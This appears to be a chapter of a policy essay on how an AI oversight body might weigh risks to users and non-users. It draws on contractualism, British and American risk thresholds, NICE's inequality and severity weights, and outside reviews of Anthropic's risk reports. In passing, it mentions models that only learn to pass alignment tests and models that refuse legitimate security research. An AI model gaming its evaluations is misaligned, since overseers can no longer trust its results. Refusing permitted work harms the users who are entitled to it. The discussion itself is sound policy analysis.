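The principle can produce an odd sequence of judgements in which enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death, enough lost fingers outweigh a case of paralysis, and so on down to headaches, yet no number of headaches outweighs the death. Patrick Tomlin has argued that views of this kind break plausible rules of consistency, and Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends them against his criticism. An oversight body that compares only release and refusal may never face this problem. It could arise with more options, such as a delay, a limited release and a release with safeguards, if each option were judged better than one of the others and worse than another.

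### The objection from ordinary life

Elizabeth Ashford raised the standard objection to ex post contractualism, using the example of air travel. Parts occasionally fall off aircraft and injure people below. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, supposes that ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and that each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of a severe injury. About ten of them will be injured, including Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. Losing an arm is far worse than missing a holiday, so it seems that nobody may fly. The same reasoning would rule out most ordinary activities.

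Requiring everyone's actual consent would lead to the same paralysis. As Hansson points out, each resident of a town could veto the others' cars and coal fires.

Endörfer replies that compensation removes many of these objections. If $500,000 fully makes up for Jeb's injury and he receives it, the people who would lose air travel under a ban have the strongest remaining complaint. But the money has to go to the injured. Paying all ten million people 50 cents in advance would cost the same $5 million and be worth the same to each of them in expectation, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to reject it. Endörfer finds it callous to say that Jeb, having received his 50 cents, is owed nothing more. This is a reason to use the levy on AI users in the earlier fraud example to refund actual victims instead of paying every pensioner a small sum.

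Compensation cannot help the ten dead patients, but Endörfer has another reply for fatal harms. Ambulances that run red lights kill some people and save others. If they save more than they kill, an ex post contractualist can let the larger number break the tie, because the losses on both sides are equally grave. Similarly, the body could approve the coding assistant despite the ten deaths if hospitals used it to repair faulty software and this saved 30 patients a year. The body therefore needs to know the size of the largest individual benefits as well as the total.

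Where neither reply works, Endörfer accepts that the theory is demanding, and suggests that perhaps aircraft shouldn't fly over homes.

Endörfer also limits the veto to foreseeable harms, where it is nearly certain that someone will suffer. (He puts the line at roughly a one-in-n risk for each of n people, but if the risks are independent, the chance that anyone is hurt is only 63%.) Below that line, contractualists may discount a harm by how unlikely it is. This makes everyday activities easier to permit, but it is troubling for catastrophic risks. A contractualist would count the ten near-certain deaths from the coding assistant in full but could discount a 1% chance that a model kills a million people, even though the expected number of deaths is a thousand times higher.

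### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what can override it. A larger total benefit isn't enough, because that standard would let some people gain by endangering others. But if every risk had to benefit each person it endangered, nearly all traffic would have to stop.

Hansson's solution is to consider all the risks that people impose on one another. A woman may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while the factory that makes something she does buy endangers somebody else. Exposing her to risk is acceptable if it is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to ...". The system has to be equitable because an arrangement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. For example, one class might do all the dangerous work and end up only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

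On this view, an oversight body has to judge the coding assistant together with other AI systems. The 10 million non-users may benefit from some of those systems, such as diagnostic tools, whose risks fall partly on the assistant's users. Approving the assistant could then be part of a fair exchange. But approval would be unfair if the non-users were people with poor internet access who carried the risks of one system after another. To tell which is the case, the body would need a running record of who had gained and lost from its earlier approvals.

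Hansson calls the rule preliminary and doesn't explain how to measure a fair share. Jeb is a hard case for it, because he has opted out of much of what he might receive in return.

### Cigarettes, painkillers and rockets

Regulators of other products have had to decide how to count nonusers. Under the American tobacco law of 2009, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that allowing it is appropriate for protecting public health. The agency must consider the whole population, including "users and nonusers", and ask whether existing users would become more likely to quit and whether other people would become more likely to start.

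Suppose an e-cigarette would lead 100,000 smokers to switch, gaining two healthy years each, and 80,000 teenagers to start, losing three years each. The smokers would gain 200,000 years in total and the teenagers would lose 240,000, so the product would fail the test, even though every smoker who switched would benefit. The test counts non-users but puts no separate limit on their losses. People who breathe secondhand smoke are a better example of third parties in the usual sense than the teenagers, who would choose to use the product.

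The FDA has traditionally judged a prescription drug mainly by its effects on the patients who take it. That approach works less well for opioid painkillers, because the pills also reach people without a prescription. A patient's child may swallow them, and a relative may take or sell them. The FDA asked the US National Academies for advice, and in 2017 a National Academies committee urged the agency to count harms to households and communities in its decisions about opioids. In draft guidance two years later, the FDA included the risks that misuse and accidental exposure pose to people other than the patient.

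A general-purpose AI model raises a similar problem, since some of its worst harms come from a few people who misuse it. Restrictions meant for them also burden everyone else. A model may refuse a security researcher's legitimate requests, just as a patient in severe pain may have trouble getting a prescription.

American rules for rocket launches separate people who choose the risk from people who don't. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later adopted a single limit of 1 in 10,000 expected public casualties per launch for all three together. At that limit, 200 launches a year would cause about one casualty every 50 years. AI companies that assess each catastrophic risk separately have no such combined limit.

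This limit does not cover paying passengers. Instead, since 2004 federal law has required operators to tell passengers about the risks, warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and then get their written consent. Congress has banned most federal rules to protect the people on board, and in 2024 it extended that ban until 2028. Passengers may therefore accept a very high risk, but no benefit to them can justify exceeding the limit for people on the ground.

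### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive drew a similar distinction in guidance from 2001, which suggests that a yearly risk of death is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Regulators should normally refuse an activity that exceeds these tolerability thresholds, whatever its benefits. One reason for the tenfold difference is that workers know something about the dangers, get paid and can in principle leave, although a miner in a town with one employer might feel he had little choice.

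A risk below about one in a million a year counts as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report the same upper and lower figures for public risk from British nuclear plants. The coding assistant's risk to non-users is at the lower figure, so a regulator using these figures might ask for little more, despite the ten deaths a year. If the same ten deaths were all among 10,000 hospital patients, each patient's risk would be ten times the public limit, and the regulator would refuse approval.

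The guidance also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of one at a site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law uses almost the same number of deaths to define a catastrophe, but it doesn't set a maximum probability. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly chance that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

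Between the intolerable and the broadly acceptable levels, a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator has to keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the coding assistant caused 20 deaths a year, so that non-users faced a risk of two in a million and ALARP applied. A safeguard costing £40 million a year would prevent six of the deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £12 million, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard. Under ALARP, the developer has to install it unless a cost of 3.3 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, which it would be if the regulator drew the line at three times the benefit but not at five.

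The line works much like the multiplier for harm to third parties at the start of this section. With a multiplier of five, the regulator requires the developer to spend up to £10 million to prevent a death. This requirement is easiest to defend when whoever creates the risk also pays to reduce it. With AI, users often bear part of the burden, because a filter that stops criminals also blocks some legitimate requests.

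Critics say ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. Its vagueness would be a particular problem for AI, where a developer and a regulator might disagree about the number of deaths as well as the meaning of "grossly".

### Risk thresholds for AI

In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them define the thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues propose using both kinds of threshold. A company or regulator would first set a risk limit, such as the largest acceptable increase in the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. It would then trace how a model could lead to that damage and work out which capabilities would push the risk past the limit without further safeguards. Those capabilities would become the thresholds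 for everyday decisions. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform a decision but not determine it, because the estimates are still unreliable.

Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to finish a model and then decide that its risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate the chance of success at each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. Modest errors can still compound if they all go in the same direction. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 3.1% chance. If every assessor says 40%, the estimate falls to 1.0%, about a third of the true figure.

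The scope of the limit matters as much as its level. A limit on risk over 12 months would fit a company's planning, but a terrorist might take several years to develop a weapon. A limit that covered only direct effects would include malicious use but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Koessler and colleagues also recommend measuring increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

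Some regulators have set the acceptable level of risk by looking at risks that people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. Because drivers choose to drive, this is better evidence for limits on risks to users than for limits on risks to third parties. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places that people often can't leave, such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An oversight body for AI could also set stricter limits for people who can't avoid a system, such as welfare claimants assessed by an algorithm.

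Someone also has to show that a system meets the limit. In the nuclear industry and several others, operators write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on deployment, while engineers in other industries build the argument from early design until the system is retired. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests support this criticism because they harmed third parties before release. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

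### What AI users agree to

A rocket passenger consents to one flight in a known vehicle, and the worst outcome is obvious. AI users seldom know as much about what they are accepting. In medicine, valid consent requires adequate information, a voluntary choice and the capacity to decide. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that generative AI undermines these conditions when people consent to the use of their personal data. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks can't foresee everything a model might later say in their voice, and removing the recordings' influence from a trained model is very difficult.

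Consent to risk has some of the same problems. Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and a user who accepted the risks of one version may know almost nothing about the risks of its replacement.

Many users have little choice about which AI systems they use. An employee has to use the assistant the company bought, and a patient rarely picks the software that reads a scan. Their position is closer to that of British workers, whose risks regulators limit even though the workers are paid. An oversight body would be wrong to treat these users like rocket passengers, who choose to fly.

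Even valid consent would cover only the user's own losses. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether AI agents, which act with little supervision, should copy their users' attitudes to risk. They imagine a diner who chooses a 50% chance of a table at a popular restaurant over a guaranteed table at a mediocre one. If the gamble fails, the diner loses a good dinner. But if an agent copied a reckless user's attitude while driving a lorry, other people on the road would bear much of the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast agents that copy their users' attitudes with agents whose attitudes developers set or tightly constrain. The second approach is safer wherever an agent's mistakes can hurt third parties.

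### Nobody consents to a catastrophe

Neither users nor third parties have consented to the risk of a catastrophe, so consent can't distinguish between them. Someone who pays for a chatbot has not agreed to risk an epidemic, and refusing to use the chatbot would not protect them from one. A vote might make the decision to approve a system more legitimate, but 99 voters can't consent for the one who objects. Requiring unanimous consent would let any one person block approval. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could claim the same right to block a refusal, because they have not consented to the risk of going without the system.

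Philosophers often turn to hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps, because no single rule for decisions under risk would be acceptable to everyone. Even people who share a rule can disagree. For example, older and younger people could accept very different risks for the same 20 extra years of life.

Contractualism offers surprisingly little protection against imposed risks. An ex ante contractualist who measures well-being in years of life would approve the AI system described earlier, which adds a tenth of a year to every life but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. An ex post contractualist who follows Endörfer could discount the deaths because they are so unlikely.

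A tolerability threshold would rule that system out. If the danger fell within a single year, its probability would be five times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and this accident would kill everyone. The British regulator did not design that limit for human extinction, and it is hard to extend that far. If the acceptable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. No developer could show that a powerful model met it. An oversight body that applied it to each model separately would also have to refuse a model whose own risk slightly exceeded the limit but which prevented a much larger risk, such as a natural pandemic. A workable limit would have to be far less strict and apply to the change in total risk.

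## Who sets the weights

If an oversight body wants to limit the change in total risk, someone has to choose the limit. Someone also has to choose the inequality aversion parameter and any multiplier for harm to third parties. A public body can fix such numbers in a formula, let a committee decide in each case, or take them from surveys of the public. NICE does all three. It gets the quality-of-life scores behind its QALYs from members of the public, weights severe illness by formula, and leaves inequality to its committees' judgement.

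### NICE's rule on inequality

Since May 2025, drug companies have been able to give NICE a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) as supporting evidence. According to NICE's *Support document*, the analysis should divide the population into fifths by deprivation and show each fifth's gain, its share of the opportunity cost, and the difference between the two.

NICE does not then let companies multiply these figures by equity weights, whether from Atkinson's formula or another. If a committee finds that a drug would substantially reduce inequality, it can instead accept a higher cost per QALY. When the rule took effect, NICE usually recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 for each QALY gained, and wanted an increasingly strong case above £30,000. (It revised its manual in March 2026 for a change in this threshold.) A drug that increases inequality can face a lower limit.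 Both adjustments are for exceptional cases. When it proposed the rule, NICE explained that committees do not make recommendations for particular social groups. They therefore have to reach one decision about a drug that helps poor patients more than rich ones.

NICE gave its reasons for refusing weights in its *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025), a reply to 26 organisations and individuals, 11 of them companies or trade bodies. One reason is that studies of public attitudes produce very different numbers. This had already caused trouble when NICE assessed exa-cel, a gene-editing treatment for two inherited blood disorders. Researchers often set ε at 11, but the outside academics reviewing the company's evidence preferred a newer estimate of 3.5, according to Healthcare Economist's *What are NICE's concerns with distributional cost effectiveness analysis (DCEA)?* With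 the life expectancies from the English survey, lowering ε from 11 to 3.5 reduces the value of a year for the poorest fifth from about 7 years for the richest fifth to 1.9.

NICE's other reason is that inequalities differ in kind. Poor people may get a disease more often, or get it equally often but have more trouble seeing a specialist. NICE wants committees to consider an inequality's cause, its size and the quality of the evidence for it. Weaker evidence normally means a smaller adjustment to the threshold. Committees can make an exception, which a fixed ε wouldn't allow, if the evidence is weak because a group has faced barriers to care or to taking part in research. Otherwise the group's exclusion from trials would also count against it here.

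### The weight inside a committee's decision

One respondent objected that when a committee moves the threshold, it is already applying an implicit weight. NICE replied that its committees' adjustments vary too much from case to case to amount to a fixed weight. That is true, but each decision still implies a weight for that case, which a reader can work out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a committee accepts £36,000 per QALY instead of £30,000 because 30% of a drug's benefits go to the most deprived fifth. It is treating the drug's QALYs as worth 1.2 times the QALYs that other patients lose. If those losses fall equally on every fifth, and only the most deprived fifth gets an extra weight w, then

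(0.7 + 0.3w) / (0.8 + 0.2w) = 1.2,

which gives a w of about 4.3. If a second committee makes the same allowance for a drug that delivers 40% of its benefits to the most deprived fifth, the implied weight is only 2.25. Both committees have been equally generous to the manufacturer, but the first has put nearly twice as high a value on a poor patient's health. Neither is likely to notice unless somebody does the sum.

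Other respondents wanted NICE to adopt temporary weights while it paid for better research, much as it had done with the scores for a standard questionnaire on quality of life. NICE answered that it can't calculate a QALY without quality-of-life scores, whereas a company can leave out the inequality analysis. It also doubted that more research would ever produce agreement on one set of weights. These are good reasons for not making a number compulsory, but weaker reasons for stopping companies from showing results at several values of ε, which would let a committee see whether the disagreement matters.

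NICE's standard assumptions can matter as much as the weights. Its analysts start by dividing the opportunity cost equally, then test a "slight" and a "moderate" gradient, in which the most deprived fifth of the population bears 22% or 24% of it. Love-Koh and colleagues estimated 26% for the NHS, higher than either figure. According to NICE, critics think such estimates overstate the gradient.

The artery scans for men of 65 show how much the choice of split matters. With the uneven split that Premji and colleagues used, the most deprived fifth loses 106 QALYs and everyone else gains 423. An equal split reduces the loss to 21 and the others' gain to 338. If only the most deprived fifth gets extra weight, the programme stops being worthwhile at a weight of 4 with the uneven split and 16 with the equal one. A committee that saw only the equal split could approve the scans without having to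 think hard about fairness.

### Two submissions in fourteen months

NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting, lists only two submissions that committees had considered since the change.

One was for pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, given with chemotherapy and radiotherapy for high-risk cervical cancer. The company used a web-based tool to estimate how patients were spread across the five deprivation groups. The committee criticised the estimate because the figures covered a broader group of cervical cancer patients, and because the company had explained few of its assumptions and had not tested how much they mattered. But the committee had evidence that cervical cancer is more common and kills more often in deprived areas. It accepted that the drug could reduce inequality, and said this could count when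 it considered an acceptable cost per QALY. The board paper gives no figure for the allowance.

The other submission was for zanidatamab, a treatment for a type of advanced cancer of the bile ducts and nearby organs. Its manufacturer used the same tool. This time the committee saw no substantial difference between deprived and better-off areas among eligible patients. Taking this and the number of patients into account, it judged the effect on inequality negligible.

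Both decisions went in the direction the evidence supported, but two cases cannot show whether committees are consistent. NICE says it expected few submissions because the analysis is expensive and the rule is meant for exceptional cases. It has also had to train its committees. In one session, members' mean rating of their own understanding of how inequality should affect a decision rose from "average" to "good".

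Who decides to submit is a bigger problem than the small number of submissions. A company has a reason to pay for the analysis if its drug narrows the gap between rich and poor, and a reason not to if the drug widens it. Committees can lower the threshold as well as raise it, but they will rarely see the evidence for lowering it. Some respondents to the consultation warned that a one-sided approach would be biased and would raise the NHS's costs. Others feared that penalising drugs that increase inequality would discourage innovation. NICE agrees that the approach should work in both directions, and is looking for a cheap way to identify such drugs itself. An oversight body for AI would have the same difficulty if it relied on developers to volunteer figures on who loses from their models.

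### A formula for severity

NICE does give extra weight to severe illness. Since 2022 it has multiplied QALYs by a fixed weight that depends on how much health patients lose under existing treatment. Analysts measure this loss both in QALYs and as a share of the QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect, then use whichever measure gives the higher weight.

| QALYs lost | Share of remaining QALYs lost | Weight |
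|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

A 50-year-old who could expect 25 more QALYs in normal health but only 10 with a disease loses 15 QALYs, or 60%, so the weight is 1.2. An 85-year-old who could expect 4 QALYs but will get only 0.1 loses 3.9, but that is 97.5% of what he had left, so the weight is 1.7. With a normal limit of £30,000, the NHS could pay up to £51,000 for each unweighted QALY that a treatment gives him.

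A company can work out in advance which weight its drug will get, and a patient group can check the result. But the weights jump arbitrarily. A drug for patients who lose 17.9 QALYs gets a weight of 1.2, while one for patients who lose 18.1 gets 1.7, so the same benefit is worth 42% more.

The contrast with inequality is awkward for NICE, because its severity weights don't come from a settled measurement of public values either. NICE set them so that they would cost about as much in total as the extra weight for end-of-life treatments that they replaced. It could presumably agree on a provisional weight for deprivation too. The best defence of treating the two differently, though it weakens as the data improve, is that every submission already contains the figures needed to calculate severity, but few contain reliable figures on what a drug does for poor and rich patients.

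### Parliament and the regulators

Britain has no formula for weighing AI risks and no committee with the power to apply one. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the gaps in the country's rules, putting the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds first. It said that government, accountable to Parliament and advised by researchers, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It also warned that under the current voluntary arrangement, nothing guarantees that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from a public one.

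Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf, but not a safety board in San Francisco. But elected governments also change their minds, and the American income weights lasted little more than a year. Another difficulty in Britain is that many regulators have some responsibility for AI but none coordinates them, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights found. Unless Parliament sets common values, the regulator for banks and the regulator for medical devices could put different weights on the same person's loss.

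The work could be divided as it is in British health care, where the government regards NICE's general threshold as a matter of public policy, but the law stops ministers from dictating what NICE recommends. For AI, Parliament could set a limit on risk and a range for the weights, and an independent body could apply them to each model. This would give developers some protection from a hostile minister, and the public could hold Parliament responsible for the limit.

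The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could keep a dangerous model out of British hospitals, but that would not protect anyone in Britain from an epidemic that someone abroad used the model to start. The committee is therefore also gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

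### Developers as their own judges

At present, developers mostly estimate the risk of their own models and decide how much risk is acceptable. They can also change these rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained in October 2026 that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

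NICE makes much the same case for its committees' discretion, but the members of those committees don't sell the drugs they assess. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A company can still use its discretion cautiously. A month after Amodei's reply, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, though nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

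Outside reviewers have begun to check such judgements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

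The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept their conclusions.

METR saw much more information for its next reviews, in November, but less of it was made public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. NICE also keeps some companies' data confidential, but the committee that reads the data makes the recommendation, whereas METR can only publish an opinion.

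These reviews also show that a threshold fixed in advance still leaves room for judgement, since a company and its reviewer can agree about the risk a model poses and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

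Calling a risk "low" is partly a value judgement, too. A reviewer can say that 1 in 1,000 is a fair estimate of the chance of disaster, but cannot decide for the people exposed to it that this is low enough. For the loss of human control over AI, even the estimate is in doubt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure this risk, that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to disprove, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to pass them. By contrast, NICE and its critics agree on how to count QALYs, even though they disagree about how to weight them.

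### What researchers and the public think

The third source of values is the public. Whether experts or the public decided would matter less if both wanted the same things. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared how 4,260 AI researchers and British adults answered the same questions. The researchers, from 92 countries, answered in the summer of 2024, while the public surveys date from 2023.

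Researchers and the public disagreed mostly about benefits. Among the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. More than a third of the public did not believe AI could improve people's lives at all, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The two groups were much closer on harms, and both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as their top three.

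An oversight body staffed by AI researchers would therefore probably recognise the public's worries but expect more benefit from AI than the public does, and so approve more systems. It might still care about how the harms are distributed, since a large majority of the researchers worried that some people would suffer more from AI than others, and almost all thought regulators should consider the effects on different groups.

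The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States. In a comparison published in 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much.

These comparisons require some caution because only about 5% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey, and those who did may care more than most about AI's place in society. All the answers also predate the 2026 break-ins.

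When O'Donovan and colleagues asked the researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 7% named jobs. The study presents this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to extreme risks. The result is good evidence of what researchers think about most, but a poor guide to how much risk they would accept, because someone whose main worry is unemployment may still refuse a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction.

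### The question that polls rarely ask

To set a weight, an oversight body needs to know what people would give up. Most polls ask whether people are worried, or whether the benefits are greater than the risks, and neither answer shows how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. Some questions come closer. In a survey of 475 members of an American association of AI researchers, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing human-level AI directly, but the result doesn't show what profile they would accept.

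A British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes asked people to choose among four opinions about how far an AI system should explain its decisions if explanations made it less accurate. When O'Donovan and colleagues put the same trade-off to AI researchers, the researchers cared less about explanation, on average, than the public did. An oversight body could use these results when it judges a system for medical scans or loan applications. But the person who wants the explanation may also be the one affected by the errors, so the answers do not show how much risk people would impose on a stranger.

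The surveys of health inequality aversion are a better model because they made people choose between programmes with stated gains for rich and poor. A similar survey on AI could describe a system that adds six healthy months to each user's life and kills a certain number of non-users, then raise the number until the respondent refuses. Researchers could repeat it for a system with a small chance of causing a very large disaster. They should expect some of the same problems, because the American respondents who took longer over their answers gave much lower weights, and few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in 100,000.

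Somebody also has to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose 60% of people would accept at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophe in return for better medical care, and the other 40% would accept up to 1 in 100. The median answer is one in a million, but the average is about 1 in 250, which is 4,000 times as high. A regulator who promised to follow public opinion could defend either figure, so the choice between them would affect the result more than most of the interviews would.

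Members of a citizens' panel can consider a question in more depth than poll respondents because they hear evidence for several days, question experts and argue with one another before they answer. NICE used to have a standing Citizens Council of this kind to advise on the values behind its decisions. For AI, a panel could examine one real approval and say how many deaths among non-users it would tolerate for which benefits. Its members would have time to notice when their answers conflicted. But a panel of 30 people can easily include no one from a small group that carries most of the risk, and whoever picks the expert witnesses strongly influences the result.

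Deciding whom to poll is a harder problem than wording the question. A poll of Americans leaves out about 96% of the world's people, including most of those an American model could harm. Pollsters could ask the same question in every country, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give each one. If each person counts equally, India and China would supply more than a third of the answers, and few governments elsewhere would let the result decide what their own citizens may use.

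Future people can't answer surveys. Pollsters can ask living people how much they would sacrifice for those born in the next century, but this measures the generosity of the living, not how much future people stand to lose. A government can appoint someone to speak for future people, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner. Such a representative can object to a decision that everyone alive would be happy with. But nobody can ask future people whether they agree with their representative, and if the decision leads to extinction, there will never be anyone to ask.

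## A worked approval decision

Suppose an oversight body is deciding whether to approve a general-purpose AI model with strong medical skills. It can refuse approval, allow release to everyone, or allow a restricted release in which the developer verifies its customers and blocks some requests. Every input in this example is invented, and real figures could favour a different option.

The population has three groups of equal size. Heavy users gain the most, because the model catches their illnesses early, and light users gain a little. Non-users lose health under full release, because criminals use the model to attack the hospitals that treat non-users. The restrictions prevent those attacks but also make the model less useful. All figures are in healthy years per person.

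| Group | Expected without the model | Change under full release | Change under restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 72 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Light users | 68 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Non-users | 62 | −0.10 | 0 |

### Equal weights

If a healthy year counts the same for everyone, full release adds an average of (0.30 + 0.10 − 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.100 healthy years per person, and restricted release adds (0.18 + 0.08 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.087. Full release is better by about five days per person. Under full release, each heavy user gains 44 more days than under restricted release, each light user gains seven more, and each non-user loses 37.

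Refusal is already ruled out, because restricted release makes two groups better off and nobody worse off. Asaria and colleagues use dominance tests like this to eliminate options before choosing a value for the inequality aversion parameter, ε. The tests can't rank full release against restricted release, because full release has the higher total but leaves the worst-off group with less.

The result at equal weights is fragile. If non-users lost more than 0.14 years instead of 0.10, restricted release would be the better option even without extra weight for the worse off. The same would be true if both sets of benefits were at least 29% smaller than forecast and the harm stayed the same. HM Treasury requires analysts to adjust for optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs, and a developer's forecast for its own model would need the same adjustment.

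### Extra weight for the worse off

With Atkinson's weights, a group's weight is proportional to its expected health raised to the power −ε. If a heavy user has a weight of 1, a light user's is (72/68)^ε and a non-user's is (72/62)^ε. The two kinds of release are equally good when what users gain from the fuller version matches what non-users lose:

0.12 + 0.02 × (72/68)^ε = 0.10 × (72/62)^ε.

This happens at an ε of about 2.4, where a non-user's year counts 1.43 times as much as a heavy user's. Above that, restricted release is the better option.

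At 10.95, the value that Robson and colleagues found in England, the weights are 1, 1.87 and 5.14. Summed over one person from each group, the results are

full release: 0.30 + 0.10 × 1.87 − 0.10 × 5.14 = −0.03

restricted release: 0.18 + 0.08 × 1.87 + 0 = +0.33.

Full release now does slight net harm. It scores below refusal once ε exceeds about 10.5, so at the American median of 9.1 it would still be better than refusal. An earlier analysis of English attitudes, quoted by Asaria and colleagues, gave a 95% confidence interval for ε of 9.23 to 13.54. Across that range, the score for full release falls from +0.07 to −0.24. Kolm's weights, which depend on the absolute gap in health, give +0.03 at the English value of α. The body therefore shouldn't announce that full release is worse than refusal. It can say with much more confidence that restricted release is better than full release, because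 that holds under either formula and at every survey estimate of ε mentioned so far, from 3.5 to 28.9.

An analyst could still get this wrong by using the exponent of 1.3 from HM Treasury's current formula for income weights. That would rank full release first, but the exponent applies to money, not to healthy years.

Even restricted release widens the gap between heavy users and non-users, from 10 years to 10.18, so a strict egalitarian might prefer to refuse the model altogether.

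### A chance that everyone dies

Now go back to equal weights and suppose that full release also has a chance p of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, at a cost of 40 healthy years each. The expected gain from full release becomes 0.100 − 40p, which is zero when p is 0.100 ÷ 40, or 1 in 400. (Strictly, people get the 0.100 only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, which changes the answer to 1 in 401.)

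That limit applies if the only alternative is refusal. If the body can also choose a restricted release without the catastrophic risk, only the extra 0.0133 years from full release can justify that risk. The limit is then 0.0133 ÷ 40, or 1 in 3,000. A body that compared full release only with refusal would set the limit 7.5 times too high.

The restrictions might remove only part of the danger. If they removed half, full release would add only half of p, and the limit would be 1 in 1,500. Restricted release would then also have to be compared with refusal, and at equal weights it would fail if its own risk were above about 1 in 460.

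If each group counted only its own expected years, heavy users would prefer full release to restricted release up to a risk of 1 in 333, and light users up to 1 in 2,000. Non-users would reject full release however low the risk, because they lose even if nothing goes wrong.

Restricted release also gives the body time to learn. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 1,000, and a trial under restrictions would show which. Immediate full release is worth 0.100 − 40 × 0.0005 = 0.080 years a person, less than the 0.087 from permanent restrictions. If the body starts with restrictions and lifts them only if the trial shows that p is zero, it can expect (0.100 + 0.087) ÷ 2, or about 0.093, minus whatever users lose during the trial. HM Treasury recommends this kind of analysis, called real options analysis, for uncertain projects that are hard to reverse. A real trial would rarely give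 such a clear answer, and the absence of a disaster would be very weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000.

### A hundred later generations

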